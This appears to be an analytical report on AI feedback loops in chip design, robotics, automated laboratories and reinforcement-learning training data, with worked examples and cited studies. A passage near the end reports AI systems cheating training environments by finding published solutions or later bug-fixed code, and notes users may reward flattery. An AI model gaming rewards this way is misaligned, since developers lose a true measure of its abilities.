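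Investors have high hopes for this technology, but their funding is not evidence that it works. Ricursive launched in December 2025 with $35 million in funding at a $750 million valuation. Less than two months later it raised another $300 million at a $4 billion valuation, with Nvidia's investment arm among the backers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ricursive Intelligence nabs $300M to speed up chip design with AI* (2026). At that point it had no commercial chip and no public benchmark results, according to CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips*. Unconventional AI, a start-up with a related idea, had already raised $475 million before shipping a product.

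In October 2026, Ricursive's founders said that their technology optimises a whole chip at once, according to Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026). Engineers usually divide a chip into dozens of blocks and optimise each one separately. The founders say their approach produces unusual curved layouts, and they promised more details later. Whole-chip layout is an ambitious goal, given that AlphaChip became slower and less stable in Cheng and colleagues' tests as designs grew.

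Goldie argues that companies could afford custom chips for many more purposes if a design took a week instead of six months to two years. If design now takes 24 months, a one-week design would cut the total from 30 months to just over six, with manufacturing still taking six. But Ricursive's tools would also have to speed up architecture, RTL and verification, or engineers would still spend much of the original 24 months on those stages.

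### The data flywheel in chip design

Simulated feedback is plentiful. With Cheng and colleagues' settings, one AlphaChip training run generates about 100,000 trial layouts (400 rounds of 256), each with a proxy cost. By contrast, Google has disclosed only 57 AlphaChip layouts that it used in real chips between 2020 and 2024.

A finished chip gives more accurate feedback, because engineers can measure its speed, power use and faults directly. But these measurements come long after the layout is done, and they depend on the rest of the design too. If a chip runs slower than expected, the cause may be the layout, the circuit or the manufacturing process. Google also doesn't manufacture the layouts it rejects, so it can't find out whether one of them would have worked better.

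Measurements from real chips could still be valuable if engineers used them to correct the simulator. Suppose wires of a certain kind turn out to be 5 per cent slower than predicted. Once engineers correct the simulator for this, every later trial layout gets a more accurate score, so a few measurements can improve millions of simulated examples.

An intermediate check is to route all the wires of a layout in software and calculate their timing, which is slower than computing the proxy cost but much faster than manufacturing the chip. A company that kept these results from past projects could train a model to predict final timing from an early layout, which might give AlphaChip a better reward. Each project would then add examples for the next. This would be a real data flywheel, whereas practice on old netlists with the same proxy cost can't correct errors in the proxy.

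Such a dataset is hard to assemble because different companies own its parts. Chip designers own the netlists and layouts. Foundries such as TSMC, which manufacture chips for other companies, hold the measurements that link machine settings to working chips. Toolmakers such as ASML know most about the machines, and companies such as Cadence and Synopsys own the design software that calculates timing and power.

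The AlphaChip dispute shows how this limits research. Cheng and colleagues found only one public Google test design, and they had to rescale their results for one commercial process to protect the foundry's intellectual property. Goldie and colleagues complain that they couldn't get all the netlists behind the 2023 tests. Conditions have improved somewhat since 2022, as Cadence and Synopsys have changed their policies to let researchers publish the scripts that run their tools.

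Google is unusually well placed to learn from its chips because it designs them and trains its own models on them. It can compare its predictions with how each TPU generation performs in use, although it still depends on outside manufacturers. An AI company that buys its chips sees how they perform but not how they were designed. Ricursive wants its system to learn from many kinds of chips, beyond the AI chips that AlphaChip was trained on. It needs access to its customers' designs to do this, and some customers may refuse if what the system learns also helps their competitors.

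### Making more chips

Better design can't remove the need for more chips if demand grows fast enough. Goldie expects demand for compute to rise at least 10,000-fold in five years, or more than sixfold a year. Goldie sells a solution to the shortage, but the estimate isn't far above the fivefold annual growth in training compute for the largest models. As a rough comparison, a full cluster of Google's newest training chips has 2.8 times the computing power of a cluster from the previous generation, announced a year earlier. If Google repeated this gain every year for five years, each cluster would become about 170 times as powerful, and meeting a 10,000-fold rise in demand would still take almost 60 times as many clusters.

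In the chip production loop, AI and robots would supply much of that growth. In modern chip factories, machines already process the wafers and automatic vehicles carry them from one machine to the next. People still build the factories and install and maintain the equipment. Workers elsewhere mine and purify materials, assemble lithography machines from parts made by many suppliers, and build power stations and transmission lines. Robots would have to do most of these jobs before chip production could grow without more human labour.

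Some of these jobs are much harder for a robot than others. Moving a sealed box of wafers along a fixed track requires almost no judgement. A technician who replaces a faulty pump has to find the fault, reach into a crowded space, loosen parts that may be stuck and avoid contaminating the equipment. Construction sites change from day to day, so a robot can't assume things will be where they were yesterday. Forethought note that progress in robotics has been relatively slow for AI, and they expect AI to automate chip production last of the three loops.

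To show that AI has begun to drive production through this loop, one would need to know how far robots have taken over construction, maintenance and equipment manufacturing, and whether this has made factories faster or cheaper to build. An increase in the number of factories isn't enough evidence, since AI revenue can also pay for factories that people build.

### Where robots get their data

Language models started with an enormous supply of human text, but nobody had recorded a comparable supply of robot movements. Text and video can teach a robot what a pump looks like and the order in which to take it apart, but they don't record how hard to turn a stuck bolt.

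One way to collect this information is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely while it records its sensor readings and joint movements. The robot can then learn to imitate the person. The data are directly relevant but expensive, because an operator can produce at most one hour of data per hour of work. A hundred operators each recording 1,500 hours a year would produce 150,000 hours a year.

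Simulation is far cheaper. A computer can run thousands of virtual robots at once, faster than real time, and can tell exactly whether each attempt succeeded. Simulation works fairly well for walking because it needs only a reasonable model of the robot's body and the ground. Cables, liquids, soft materials and tight-fitting parts are harder to simulate, and a robot may learn a movement that works only because the simulated friction is wrong. Developers can reduce this problem by varying the friction, weight and lighting between attempts, so the robot learns movements that work under many conditions, but they still have to test those movements on real equipment.

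A fleet of working robots can provide the missing experience. Each robot records its attempts, and sensors or people judge the results. The developer trains a new version on the judged attempts and sends it to the whole fleet, much as makers of self-driving cars do. The most useful records often come from moments when a person takes over, because they show both the robot's mistake and a way to recover from it.

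This flywheel is hard to start because customers won't buy many robots that don't yet work well, and a small fleet produces little data. A company can begin with simple tasks or have remote operators help whenever a robot gets stuck. As the robots improve, each operator can support more of them, which makes a larger fleet affordable. If a robot needs help 10 per cent of the time, one operator can support at most ten robots, and at 1 per cent the limit rises to a hundred.

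Robots also fail less often as they improve. Suppose 1,000 robots each attempt a task 100 times a day. If they succeed 90 per cent of the time, they produce 10,000 failures a day to learn from, but at 99 per cent they produce only 1,000. The company would need ten times as many robots to collect failures at the old rate. The robots learn less and less from their successes, as a model does from mathematics problems it always solves, so the company has to move them on to harder tasks.

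Unlike a language model, a robot can't make attempts faster by using more chips, because real objects take time to move. Dropping a box of wafers can also destroy many chips, so a factory can't let robots learn by trial and error on the job. They would first have to practise on replicas or in simulation and work under supervision. Some mistakes, such as a slightly loose fitting, may show up only months later, when it is hard to trace them to the movement that caused them.

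How useful a robot fleet's data is for chip production depends on where the robots work. A warehouse robot can learn a lot about gripping boxes but little about replacing a vacuum pump. Chip manufacturers and their equipment suppliers control access to the places where robots could learn that. They have reason to refuse outsiders, since a robot's cameras would record some of their most closely guarded processes.

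## Can AI-run laboratory science feed back into AI?

Laboratory work is easier to automate than the maintenance of a chip factory, because a robot can run thousands of different experiments with the same few movements. Ekin Doğuş Çubuk, a materials scientist who co-founded the start-up Periodic Labs, compares mixing powders and loading a furnace to what coffee-making robots do in airports, according to Contrary Research's *Periodic Labs*. AI systems have used automated laboratories to make some chemical reactions cheaper or more productive, but there is little evidence so far that the results have improved AI itself.

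### One turn of a closed-loop laboratory

In a closed-loop or self-driving laboratory, software uses the results so far to choose the next experiment. Based on the cycle in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a laboratory that makes crystalline powders might work like this:

1. A model predicts the result of each possible recipe from earlier experiments and estimates how uncertain each prediction is.
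2. An acquisition rule uses these predictions to pick the next experiment.
3. Robots weigh and mix the ingredients, then heat them in a furnace.
4. An instrument measures the product. For crystals this is usually X-ray diffraction, in which the regular rows of atoms scatter X-rays into a pattern of peaks that helps to identify the crystal.
5. Software interprets the pattern, the model updates its predictions, and the cycle starts again.

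The acquisition rule has to balance recipes that look good against recipes about which the model knows little. *Embodied Science Agents* (2026) uses a common rule called GP-UCB (Gaussian process upper confidence bound). In simplified notation, it gives each possible experiment x a score:

score(x) = m(x) + c × s(x)

Here m(x) is the predicted result, s(x) is its uncertainty, and c sets how strongly the rule favours experiments with uncertain results. The laboratory runs the experiment with the highest score.

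Suppose a laboratory wants the purest possible powder, has three furnace temperatures left to try, and sets c to 2. It tests 850 °C first, and the powder is 48 per cent pure.

| Temperature | Predicted purity | Uncertainty | Score | Prediction after the test | Uncertainty after the test | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 °C | 62% | 4 | 70 | 59.6% | 3.2 | 66 |
| 850 °C | 58% | 10 | 78 | 48% (measured) | 0 | 48 |
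| 950 °C | 40% | 15 | 70 | 31% | 12 | 55 |

The rule chose 850 °C although the model predicted a better result at 750 °C, because the uncertainty left more room for a pleasant surprise. A Gaussian process assumes that similar experiments give related results, so one measurement also changes the predictions for the other temperatures:

new prediction = old prediction + ρ × (s / s₀) × (measured result − predicted result)

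new uncertainty = s × √(1 − ρ²)

These formulas ignore measurement error. In them, ρ (rho) is the model's correlation between the results at the two temperatures, and s and s₀ are the uncertainties before the test at the untested and tested temperatures, respectively. With ρ at 0.6, the prediction for 750 °C becomes 62 + 0.6 × (4/10) × (−10) = 59.6 per cent. The laboratory tests 750 °C next. The disappointing result at 850 °C was still useful because it made 950 °C look much less promising.

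A rule like this can only search conditions that somebody has listed, and it needs a single number to maximise. Language models can work with less preparation. *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (2026) describes SynAgent, a system whose language-model agents write their own analysis programs for new data and keep a written account of what they think is happening. In 18 experiments on thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, SynAgent found that good crystals grew only in a narrow range, from 650 to 690 °C. But language models also bring new risks. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* points out that a wrong command to a physical laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or endanger people.

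### GNoME and the A-Lab

In 2023, Google DeepMind's GNoME predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures and identified 380,000 of them as stable candidates, according to Contrary Research. But a prediction of stability doesn't include a method for making the crystal, and most predicted materials fail at the synthesis step.

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, which researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory built to make predicted materials automatically. The A-Lab cost $2 million and had three robotic arms and eight furnaces, according to Popular Science's *Tony Stark would love this new experimental materials lab*. *Artificial intelligence-driven autonomous laboratory for accelerating chemical discovery* explains how machine-learning models chose the ingredients and temperature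 for each target, a neural network identified the product from its diffraction pattern, and an algorithm called ARROWS3 looked for a better route if the first recipe failed.

The team reported that the A-Lab made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71 per cent. The lab ran 21 experiments a day, or roughly nine for each reported success. Popular Science gives its capacity as 200 samples a day, about ten times that rate.

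Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Chemistry World (2024) explains their two main objections. The first is that the A-Lab's calculations ignored compositional disorder, in which atoms of different elements share the same positions in a crystal at random. Palgrave says that two thirds of the predicted materials were ordered versions of compounds that chemists already knew in disordered form. The second objection concerns the analysis of the X-ray patterns. Software fitted a proposed crystal structure to each pattern, and Palgrave called its fits "completely novice human level".

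Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, responded in December 2023 with additional data that he said confirmed the compounds. He accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do on its own.

In their 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues gave up the claim of novelty, explaining that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The paper was originally titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, but "inorganic" has since replaced "novel". The researchers also removed a compound mistakenly included in the training data, then re-analysed the patterns of the other 40 by hand. They confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive. If the removed compound is also excluded from the targets, the success rate is 36 out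 of 57, or 63 per cent.

The correction, which was peer reviewed separately, supports the claim that an autonomous laboratory can make most of the compounds it attempts. But the misidentifications matter for a data flywheel, even if the compounds' novelty doesn't, because the A-Lab relied on its own reading of each pattern to decide whether a recipe had worked. A wrong reading could lead it to stop too early or pursue the wrong route, and a model trained on those readings would learn the same mistakes. The researchers could correct the labels more than two years later only because they had kept the raw patterns.

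### What laboratories achieved in 2025 and 2026

Language models have since taken over much of the planning. Ginkgo Bioworks (2026), a biotechnology company with a robotic laboratory, worked with OpenAI on cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell components instead of in living cells. GPT-5 designed the mixtures and interpreted the results, while people prepared and loaded the materials. A program checked every design for impossible or invented experiments before the robots ran it. The components of the best mixture cost $422 per gram of the standard test protein it produced, compared with $698 for the previously published best.

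The laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures in six months, or about 200 a day, but it did so in six rounds, so GPT-5 had only five chances to use the results to propose better mixtures. Robots can run many experiments side by side, but a model can't learn from an experiment until it ends. Ginkgo now sells the improved mixture and argues that cheaper ingredients allow more experiments for the same money, which would be a small feedback loop within biology.

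OpenAI also worked with Molecule.one, a Polish start-up whose AI platform, Maria, runs an automated chemistry laboratory. R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* describes a project on a reaction that medicinal chemists use to join two kinds of molecule. GPT-5.4 chose the reaction and proposed that a group of mild oxidants would improve it. Maria ran 10,080 reactions over two rounds, and the average yield rose from 16.6 to 25.2 per cent. Chemists then repeated some reactions by hand and got higher yields for 11 of 14 pairs of starting materials. People wrote the prompts, corrected some procedures and approved the experiments.

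A project with Google shows how a large batch can go wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Argon proposed a way to join two molecular building blocks by removing a nitrogen atom, and Maria worked out conditions for 384 experiments, but the nitrogen stayed in place. Chemists found that two ingredients used in nearly all the experiments were incompatible, which neither they nor the AI had noticed, according to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*. After they replaced one of them, 37 of 96 attempts worked, as did six of seven in a final round that carried out all the steps in one container. A smaller first batch might have revealed the fault with far fewer experiments. The project took 31 days and produced 52 compounds, 39 of them without an exact match in two large commercial catalogues, Inc. Russia reports.

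Throughput depends heavily on the material. Ginkgo's robots worked with plates that each hold 384 small liquid samples. Radical AI, a start-up with Ceder as its chief science officer, makes and tests metal alloys. Its laboratory can process a little over 25 alloys a day, according to *How Radical AI is building a self-driving materials lab* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026).

Software can also produce more ideas and plans than a laboratory can use. At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, a system generated 1,933 hypotheses about yeast involving 16 amino acids, and the researchers chose to test some that involved five of those amino acids. People still did some of the physical work, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments*. In tests of AutoLabs, a set of AI agents that writes instructions for a laboratory robot, the agents always loaded working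 instructions for four of five experiments, but the robot could fully carry out only two, R&D World reports.

None of these accounts includes a repeat by an independent laboratory. The manual repeats at Molecule.one come closest, but they were part of the original project. The results also come largely from companies that sell the laboratories or the models. Other chemists could check an improved yield or a cheaper mixture fairly easily.

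### Companies that train models on their own experiments

In the Ginkgo project, GPT-5 received the results of earlier rounds as text and data. The company mentions no retraining. The system therefore improved its designs during the project, but the model didn't change, and a later model would benefit only if OpenAI trained it on the results. Several companies want to train models on experimental results in this way.

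Periodic Labs is the clearest case. Çubuk, who led the work on GNoME, founded it in 2025 with Liam Fedus, who had led post-training at OpenAI. According to 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), Fedus noticed that GNoME used active learning, in which a model helps choose the examples it learns from next, but no language model. The founders decided to combine language models, physical simulation and a high-throughput laboratory.

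The company plans to train a language model in two stages. It first continues pretraining the model on its own simulations and measurements, a step called mid-training. It then uses reinforcement learning, with experimental results in place of the human preferences used to train chat models. If the model predicts that a recipe will produce a certain material, the laboratory tries the recipe, and the measurement determines the reward.

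Periodic also has to record why scientists ran an experiment, since a measurement is hard to learn from if its purpose is unknown. It tried having scientists wear cameras, which they disliked, and switched to voice recordings and uploaded notebooks. Even a small laboratory soon produced more data than its scientists could understand. Datamation's *Periodic Labs Powers Up for 'Scientific AI Advances'* (2025) quotes the company's claim that one experiment can generate gigabytes. But much of that may be raw instrument output, so a gigabyte can amount to a single training example.

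In September 2026, Periodic announced its first model, Neon, which interprets X-ray diffraction patterns, a task the A-Lab had struggled with. Neon has about a trillion parameters, and Periodic post-trained it on data from its own laboratory. The company claims that Neon beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on this task, but it built the benchmark itself, so the claim is weak evidence of Neon's quality. The announcement is still evidence that laboratory data have gone into training a large model. If Neon reads patterns more accurately, it could also give future experiments better labels, which would complete a data flywheel, but Periodic's claim covers only the first half, using laboratory data to train the model. As of June 2026, Contrary Research attributed investors' interest to early commercial success rather than a demonstrated scientific breakthrough.

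Lila Sciences, founded in 2023, runs automated laboratories for biology, chemistry and materials. Its chief executive says its models improve as they train on more data from those laboratories, according to Reuters' *Amazon taps AI startup Lila Sciences to find new materials*, but the article gives no measurements of the improvement. Lila has promised not to share what it learns from Amazon with other customers, so its client work may do little to improve a general model.

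Google DeepMind planned to open its first automated laboratory in Britain in 2026. According to EFE's *Google DeepMind abrirá en Reino Unido su primer laboratorio de IA*, AI would direct robotic arms to run chemistry and physics experiments around the clock. The laboratory doesn't appear to have published any results, so it can't yet count as evidence.

Leash Biosciences, an American start-up, says it has tested 6.3 million molecules against almost 1,000 proteins and made over 44 billion measurements (*ИИ-учёных будут обучать на 44 млрд результатов реальных экспериментов*, 2026). In October 2026 it introduced Minos, a set of simulated research projects built from these measurements, which lets models practise without waiting for new experiments. An AI agent chooses an experiment, and Minos returns the recorded result. Agents worked through about 100,000 sequences of experiments in the first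 six weeks.

The agents often chose unpromising experiments, and they didn't always change their strategy when results contradicted their predictions. Leash has published a preprint, some of the environments and thousands of reports on the agents' behaviour, so outsiders can examine these failures. Its approach removes the delay from training, but Minos can only provide results from experiments that Leash's robots have already run, so testing a different kind of molecule still requires a laboratory.

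### AlphaFold and the value of an archive

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting proteins' three-dimensional shapes, earned two of its researchers a share of a Nobel Prize. It learned from other scientists' measurements, collected in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures that dates from 1971. By the time AlphaFold 2 appeared half a century later, experiments had determined the structures of around 100,000 distinct proteins. Fedus attributes AlphaFold's success to this archive and argues that a machine-learning system becomes good at whatever its data and tasks train it to do.

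Materials science has no equally good collection of experiments. Papers often leave out details of how researchers made a material, and two groups may get different results from what should be the same experiment. Published values for formation enthalpy, the energy needed to assemble atoms into a given structure, vary so much that Periodic's founders consider them too noisy for predicting the next compound. Researchers also rarely publish failures. A model trained only on successful recipes can't learn where they stop working, which the laboratory in the worked example learned from its failed test at 850 °C.

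Automation could produce an archive much faster than separate research projects did over fifty years. At Ginkgo's rate of 200 experiments a day, one laboratory would run 100,000 in less than a year and a half. But Ginkgo measured how much of one protein each mixture produced, whereas the Protein Data Bank covers proteins from all kinds of organisms. A model trained on an archive of similar experiments may learn a great deal about one process and little about anything else. Periodic's founders acknowledge that nobody knows how well a model trained on superconductors will do even on magnets.

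Some companies already have large private archives. According to Benchling (2026), the drug maker Eli Lilly has trained models on decades of research data that cost more than $1 billion to produce. Benchling offers these models through its laboratory software, and biotechnology companies that use them can contribute to later versions through federated learning, in which each company trains on its own data and shares changes to the model instead of the data. insitro, which built some of the models with Lilly, says it will update them as the dataset grows. This arrangement could become a data flywheel, but in Benchling's survey fewer than a quarter of the emerging biotechnology companies most committed to AI took part in data-sharing consortia. A field without a public archive may therefore end up with several private ones, each too narrow to support an AlphaFold equivalent.

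### From laboratory results to better models

Experimental results could improve AI directly if developers trained models on them. In one full cycle, a model would propose an experiment, a laboratory would measure the result, and the developer would train a new model on it. The new model would then propose better experiments or be better at AI research.

Small models already complete a version of this cycle. The Gaussian process in the worked example updates its predictions after every measurement, and those predictions are used to choose the next experiment. Radical AI feeds its alloy measurements back into the system that predicts which alloys to make. These models get better at searching one set of materials, but this doesn't help anyone train a better language model.

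For large general models, the published evidence covers separate parts of the cycle. The projects at Ginkgo and Molecule.one show that such models can propose useful experiments, and Neon is a large model trained on laboratory data. No public account seems to show one developer completing the whole cycle and measuring an improvement in the experiments its next model proposes.

Even a complete turn of the loop might make a model better only at chemistry. The best reason to expect a wider benefit is that AI research is an experimental science. The weaknesses that Leash found, such as sticking to a plan after the data have contradicted it, would also hamper an agent that tests training algorithms, and practice on laboratory records might correct them. But software experiments offer the same kind of practice without robots or chemicals, so a developer who mainly wants to improve AI research has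 little reason to begin in a laboratory.

### From new materials to better hardware

Laboratory science could also help AI by improving its hardware. Soon after its launch, Periodic began working with semiconductor makers on removing heat from chips, according to Observer's *Jeff Bezos-Backed Startup Receives $300M Seed Round to Build an A.I. Scientist* (2025). One of its first targets is a better thermal interface material, the layer that carries heat from a chip to its cooler, t3n's *Periodic Labs* reports. Amazon plans to spend up to $100 million on experiments at Lila, and the first four problems include lower-energy cooling for data centres. Neither Periodic nor Lila has announced a material that data centres now use.

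Suppose cooling takes 20 per cent of a data centre's electricity, the chips take the rest, and a new material halves the electricity needed to cool each chip. The chips' share rises from 80 to about 89 per cent, so the same power supply can run about 11 per cent more of them. That would be valuable where electricity is scarce, but it is a one-time gain. Training compute for the largest models has recently grown about fivefold a year, which means it increases by 11 per cent in less than four weeks.

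Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, could have a larger effect. Periodic's main long-term goal is a superconductor that works at higher temperatures. The highest working temperature its founders cite at ordinary pressure is about 135 kelvin (−138 °C), so existing superconductors need powerful cooling. VEIR, a start-up that wants to replace copper with superconductors in the power supply of AI data centres, could already use a better one. It has raised $110 million, according to Dina (2026), *Superconducting power startup VEIR raises $110M for AI data centres*. Dina doesn't credit AI with discovering VEIR's superconductor.

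It is hard to say how much AI speeds up materials research inside companies. MIT has disavowed a 2024 paper by Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student there, that seemed to show large gains at one firm. The paper's figures are therefore not evidence, although some still circulate in the trade press.

There is no public record of anyone completing this hardware loop, in which a new material from an AI-run laboratory goes into chips or data centres and provides more compute for training a later model. *AI4X Roadmap* (2025) estimates that laboratory discoveries typically take 10 to 20 years to become commercial products, and presents self-driving laboratories as a way to shorten this. These laboratories can speed up the search for a material and its first tests, but manufacturers still have to learn to make the material in quantity, show that it lasts for years in use, and adapt their equipment.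 If those later stages take 12 years out of 15, a laboratory that works ten times as fast would only cut the total to a little over 12 years.

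## How do the data flywheels differ?

Ginkgo's robots tested about 200 protein mixtures a day, while Cursor's code editor handles over 400 million requests a day. These counts aren't directly comparable, because a Cursor request shows at most whether a programmer accepted a suggestion, while Ginkgo measured how much protein each mixture produced. A fair comparison also has to consider how much each example costs, how reliable its verifier is, how long the feedback takes to arrive, and who holds the data.

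Costs are the hardest of these to find. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people from AI developers and the start-ups that supply them, report that a reinforcement-learning task usually costs $200 to $2,000. They also cite an estimate from the start-up Mechanize that a developer spends about $2,400 on compute to train a model on one task. For robots, *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) released 3,629 demonstrations from a simulator and about 4,400 from a real robot arm. In both cases, a person steered the arm for about 17 seconds per demonstration.

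| Flywheel | Volume | Cost per example | Quality of the verifier | Delay | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code | Depends on compute and the supply of tasks | $200–2,000 to buy a task, about $2,400 of compute to train on it | Mathematics checkers reject 7–14% of correct answers; wrong code could pass the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks | Often seconds | AI developers and their suppliers |
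| Users' reactions | 400 million requests a day at Cursor; 1,224 ratings in three months at NVIDIA | A by-product of use, plus the work of interpreting it | Noisy; users may approve of flattery or mistakes | About 1.5 to 5 hours at Cursor | The product's provider, within privacy rules and contracts |
| Chip layouts | About 100,000 simulated layouts per AlphaChip training run; 57 disclosed layouts in real chips | About 0.2 CPU-hours per simulated layout in one test | The simulated score barely predicted timing violations (rank correlation 0.09) | Short in simulation; many months for a finished chip | Chip designers, foundries and toolmakers |
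| Robot trials | About 8,000 demonstrations in Hickok's two datasets | About 17 seconds of a person's time, plus equipment | Simulation overstated success by 9–31 percentage points | Real time on a physical robot | Robot makers and operators; some datasets are public |
| Laboratory experiments | About 20 a day at the A-Lab, 200 at Ginkgo | Materials, instruments and staff time | Manual analysis confirmed 36 of 40 A-Lab compounds | About a month per round at Ginkgo | Laboratories and their clients; some archives are public |

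The table has dollar prices only for training tasks. For the other flywheels, it lists what an example uses up.

Developers who buy cheap tasks can end up wasting money, because the compute spent on a task costs more than the task. If a $200 task has a faulty test, the developer may waste $2,400 of compute on it. Rivals can also get tasks more easily than the fresh user data that Cursor trains on, because suppliers sell some tasks to several developers. Suppliers charge four to five times as much for exclusive rights.

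### How volume and delay affect the pace

A small model with illustrative numbers shows how much the data rate can matter. Suppose a system's error falls as a power of D, the number of results it has learned from:

error = c × D^−0.3

Here c is a constant. Halving the error takes about ten times as much data, because 2^(1/0.3) is about 10. A system with 10,000 results therefore needs another 90,000.

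| Growth in data | At 100 experiments a day | At 1,000,000 checked attempts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 100,000 results | 900 days | About 2 hours |
| 100,000 to 1,000,000 results | 9,000 days (about 25 years) | About 22 hours |

Each halving of the error takes ten times as long as the one before, so the fast flywheel slows down too. Its fifth halving would take 900 days, as long as the laboratory's first. A data rate 10,000 times as high therefore gives four extra halvings, which make the error one sixteenth as large.

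Adding robots lets a laboratory run more experiments at once, but it doesn't shorten the wait for each result. A hundred such laboratories would produce the 90,000 results in nine days if they could plan every experiment in advance. But if the work needs ten rounds, each building on the last, and a round takes a month, it will take ten months however many robots there are, whereas a program with a one-minute test can go through ten rounds in ten minutes.

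The exponent of 0.3 is an assumption, but measured values can be similar. Minami, Hayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Law of Sim2Real Transfer Learning in Expanding Computational Materials Databases*, trained neural networks on simulated polymers and then fine-tuned them on laboratory measurements. For predictions of density, they estimated

error = (0.0192 + 0.338 × n^−0.265) × m^−0.239 + 0.0535

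where n is the number of simulated polymers and m the number of measured ones. Halving the part of the error that more measurements can reduce takes about 18 times as many measurements. With all 71,068 simulations and 601 measurements, the formula gives an error of about 0.061, and 0.0535 of that would remain however much data they added. This floor is uncertain, because a simpler fit in the same paper, which varied only the number of simulations, suggested that the error would approach zero.

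According to the formula, one more measurement reduced the error as much as 221 more simulations when both datasets were at full size. At that point, simulations would reduce the error more for the same money if each cost less than 1/221 as much as a measurement. The number of simulations that equal one measurement changes as either dataset grows.

### What a count of results leaves out

A million attempts at the same thousand problems contain far less information than attempts at a million different problems, but the small model counts every result as new information. Buying 90,000 separate tasks at $200 to $2,000 each would cost a developer $18 million to $180 million, and training on them would take about $216 million of compute at Mechanize's estimate. People could need months to write the tasks, while checking the answers might take two hours. Tasks also become less useful as the model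 learns to solve them, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested replacing a task once the model passes it about 70 per cent of the time.

The model also assumes that the score reflects real success at the task. People in the industry told Barber and Denain that resistance to cheating was the most important quality of a training environment. An AI may cheat by searching for a published solution, or by looking up a later version of the codebase in which a programmer has already fixed the bug. A faster flywheel gives the AI more chances to find and exploit such loopholes.

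Simulations have a related weakness in that they can all share the same error. In the polymer study, the simulations overestimated heat capacity because they left out quantum effects. Running more simulations would have repeated this error, but one accurate measurement could reveal it. For heat capacity, the benefit of extra simulations began to level off after about 10,000. It did not level off for density, which the simulations predicted well.

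Training on simulations can help a model learn from experiments, even when the simulations are biased. *Omics-scale polymer computational database transferable to real-world artificial intelligence applications* (2025), a follow-up study, compared models trained first on simulations and then on measurements with models trained on measurements alone. The models that started with simulations made better predictions for all 13 properties that had both kinds of data.

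### Narrow and broad capabilities

In the polymer studies, the simulations and measurements covered the same properties. Practice in mathematics or programming is much less certain to help with laboratory work, management or writing.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce economic value elsewhere. In their model, only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. If AI systems became much better at speeding up training code but no better at running a hospital, the software loop would still benefit.

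Better algorithms can improve both kinds of capability, but not necessarily at the same rate. For instance, doubling algorithmic efficiency might at first raise scores on tests of coding and medical judgement by ten points each. A later doubling might still add ten points in coding but only two in medicine, because progress there had come to depend on patient data. AI research could then accelerate while its effect on medicine weakened.

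Cunningham and colleagues call the clean division a strong simplification. They think a narrow acceleration could plausibly extend to other easily checked work, including many parts of mathematics and most programming. Which fields accelerate may then depend more on how good their verifiers are than on whether they are useful to AI research.

### From mathematics and code to other fields

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 reasoning models and found that most gains in mathematics did not carry over to other fields. The training method seemed to matter most, so they trained two versions of the same model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics alone. They trained one with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers, and the other to imitate a stronger model's solutions. The table gives both versions' scores in per cent.

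| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

Imitation and reinforcement learning both produced large gains in mathematics, but imitation damaged the other skills, while reinforcement learning preserved them and improved some. On four tests that need little reasoning, reinforcement learning's average relative gain was 29 per cent as large as its gain in mathematics. Almost nine tenths of that smaller gain came from CoQA, where the score started very low. A program can score all these tests, so the results are weak evidence about work that has no answer key.

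Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, came closer to testing such work. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on mathematics problems, and a program checked its answers. Another was trained on ordinary chat requests, and a reward model, a network trained on human preferences, scored its replies. The researchers then measured how often a judge preferred each copy's replies to a reference model's.

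Mathematics training raised this win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark from 4.3 to 29.9 per cent, and chat training raised it to 61.2 per cent. The gain from mathematics training was therefore 45 per cent of the gain from chat training. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, it was 71 per cent. More checkable data didn't seem to close the gap. A model trained on 46 times as many questions with reference answers, from many subjects, reached only 30.3 per cent on AlpacaEval.

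Chat training was almost as good for mathematics as mathematics training (79.2 against 79.8 per cent on one benchmark), although it helped less on the hardest competition problems. Both raised one coding score by about 24 points. The similar gains from different prompts suggest that the training partly drew out skills the model already had, which might not happen in a model that has had more post-training. A language model judged the chat replies, so the results may partly reflect its preferences.

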